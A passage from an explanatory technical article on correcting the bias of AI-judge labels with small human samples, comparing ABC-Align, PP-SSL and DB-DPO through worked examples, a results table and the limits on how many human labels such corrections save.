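ABC-Align therefore takes a weighted average of the AI-only estimate and the best unbiased one. With plenty of AI labels, the ideal weight on the unbiased estimate is

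a = bias² / (bias² + noise²)

where bias is the judge's average error and noise is the standard error of the unbiased estimate. In the win-rate example, a bias of 6 points and a noise of 2 give a = 36 / 40 = 0.9, so the final estimate is 0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 60% = 54.6%. If the judge were off by only one point, a would be 0.2, and the estimate would stay close to the judge's.

ABC-Align applies this to each model update instead of to a win rate, and adjusts the weights during training. But it has to learn the judge's bias from the same small human sample. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, 500 human labels measure its bias to within about 4 points. With 50 labels, the margin is about 12 points, so a bias of 6 points can't be distinguished from zero.

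The main reward-model experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the Skywork preference data. The researchers kept the correct label on a small share of the pairs and reversed some of the rest at random to imitate an AI annotator. With correct labels on 1% of pairs and 20% of the others reversed, the model trained with ABC-Align ranked 77% of test pairs correctly. Training on only that 1% gave 64%, and PP-SSL, an earlier method that keeps the correction unbiased, gave 70%.

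Random reversals favour a method that treats the AI labels as correct, because such errors don't push the model towards the wrong kind of response. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used real reward models as annotators, with human labels on 5% of the pairs. The table shows accuracy on test pairs.

| AI annotator | Agreement with human labels | Human labels alone | Unweighted mixture | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
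|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The unweighted mixture improved results with the two better annotators but worsened them with the two worse ones, falling 11 points below human labels alone when the AI labels were no better than guesses. PP-SSL never did worse than human labels alone. The DB-DPO experiments did not provide this evidence, which favours correction.

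The last row is hard to believe, though. An untrained scorer's labels contain no information about human preferences, but adding them apparently raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. ABC-Align also did better with the annotator that agreed on 74% of pairs than with the one that agreed on 82%. Part of ABC-Align's advantage may come from steadier training rather than from information in the AI labels. The differences may also be noise, since the table gives no margins of error.

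The methods ranked in the same order when Frankel and colleagues trained a whole language model with DPO. With trusted labels on 5% of pairs, ABC-Align reached 72%, PP-SSL 69%, the mixture 67% and trusted labels alone 64%. Trusted labels alone reached only 68% even when they covered 30% of pairs. Frankel and colleagues call the trusted labels human, but they come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. The AI labels were again simulated by reversing labels at random, this time 10% of them. The DPO results, like those for DB-DPO, therefore come from a simulation that used no human preferences.

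### How much correction can save

A better judge saves more human labels, but developers most want help with their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

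For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. In the best case, it rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, and the developer still needs 56% of the human labels. If both are right 99% of the time, the developer still needs 50.5%. If the model is right 90% of the time and the judge 98%, the developer needs at least 19%.

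The proof is about measuring how often a model is right, so it doesn't set a limit on training with DB-DPO. But it suggests that a developer testing a frontier model should budget for at least half the human labels it would need without a judge.

The weighted correction can also do worse than human labels alone when the human sample is small. In theory this can't happen, since the developer can always set λ to 0. But Xu and Sun point out that this guarantee assumes the developer knows the best λ. In practice the developer has to estimate it from the human sample, and a poor estimate can add more noise than the AI labels remove. For roughly normal data, the correction matches human labels alone when the squared correlation is about 1 / n. With GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.18, that takes about 30 human labels.

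Correcting AI labels can also give worse results than using them uncorrected. In an artificial test with 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels, Frankel and colleagues found that training on the AI labels alone beat the unbiased corrections as long as the AI's bias was small.

### What the human sample has to represent

All these methods assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the human-labelled pairs as on the rest. Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs are about code and half are casual chats, and the judge overstates A's win rate by 10 points on code and 2 points on chats. The overall bias is 6 points. If people label only chats, because code takes longer to check, the correction is 2 points and the estimate is 58% instead of 54%. Collecting more human labels on chats would make that wrong estimate look more certain.

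DB-DPO's weights correct for differences in responses between the two sets of pairs, but the method assumes that both sets use the same mix of prompts. No weight can make up for a kind of prompt that people never labelled. Divekar warns that the correction may also get worse if users' queries change after people have labelled the sample.

For the same reason, a developer can't simply reuse labels collected by routing or RLTHF, which send people the most doubtful pairs. The judge's error rate is far higher on those pairs than elsewhere, so treating them as a random sample would overcorrect the other labels. To focus on doubtful pairs and still correct the bias, a developer could select pairs at random, give doubtful ones a higher probability of selection, and weight each label by the inverse of that probability. If doubtful pairs have a 20% chance of selection and the others 2%, a label on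 a doubtful pair counts 5 times and a label on any other pair 50 times.

The correction also treats human labels as the truth. If annotators mark the wrong response at random on 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 54% comes out as 0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 46% = 53.2%, slightly closer to 50%. A bias the annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers, carries into the result even if the judge did not have it.
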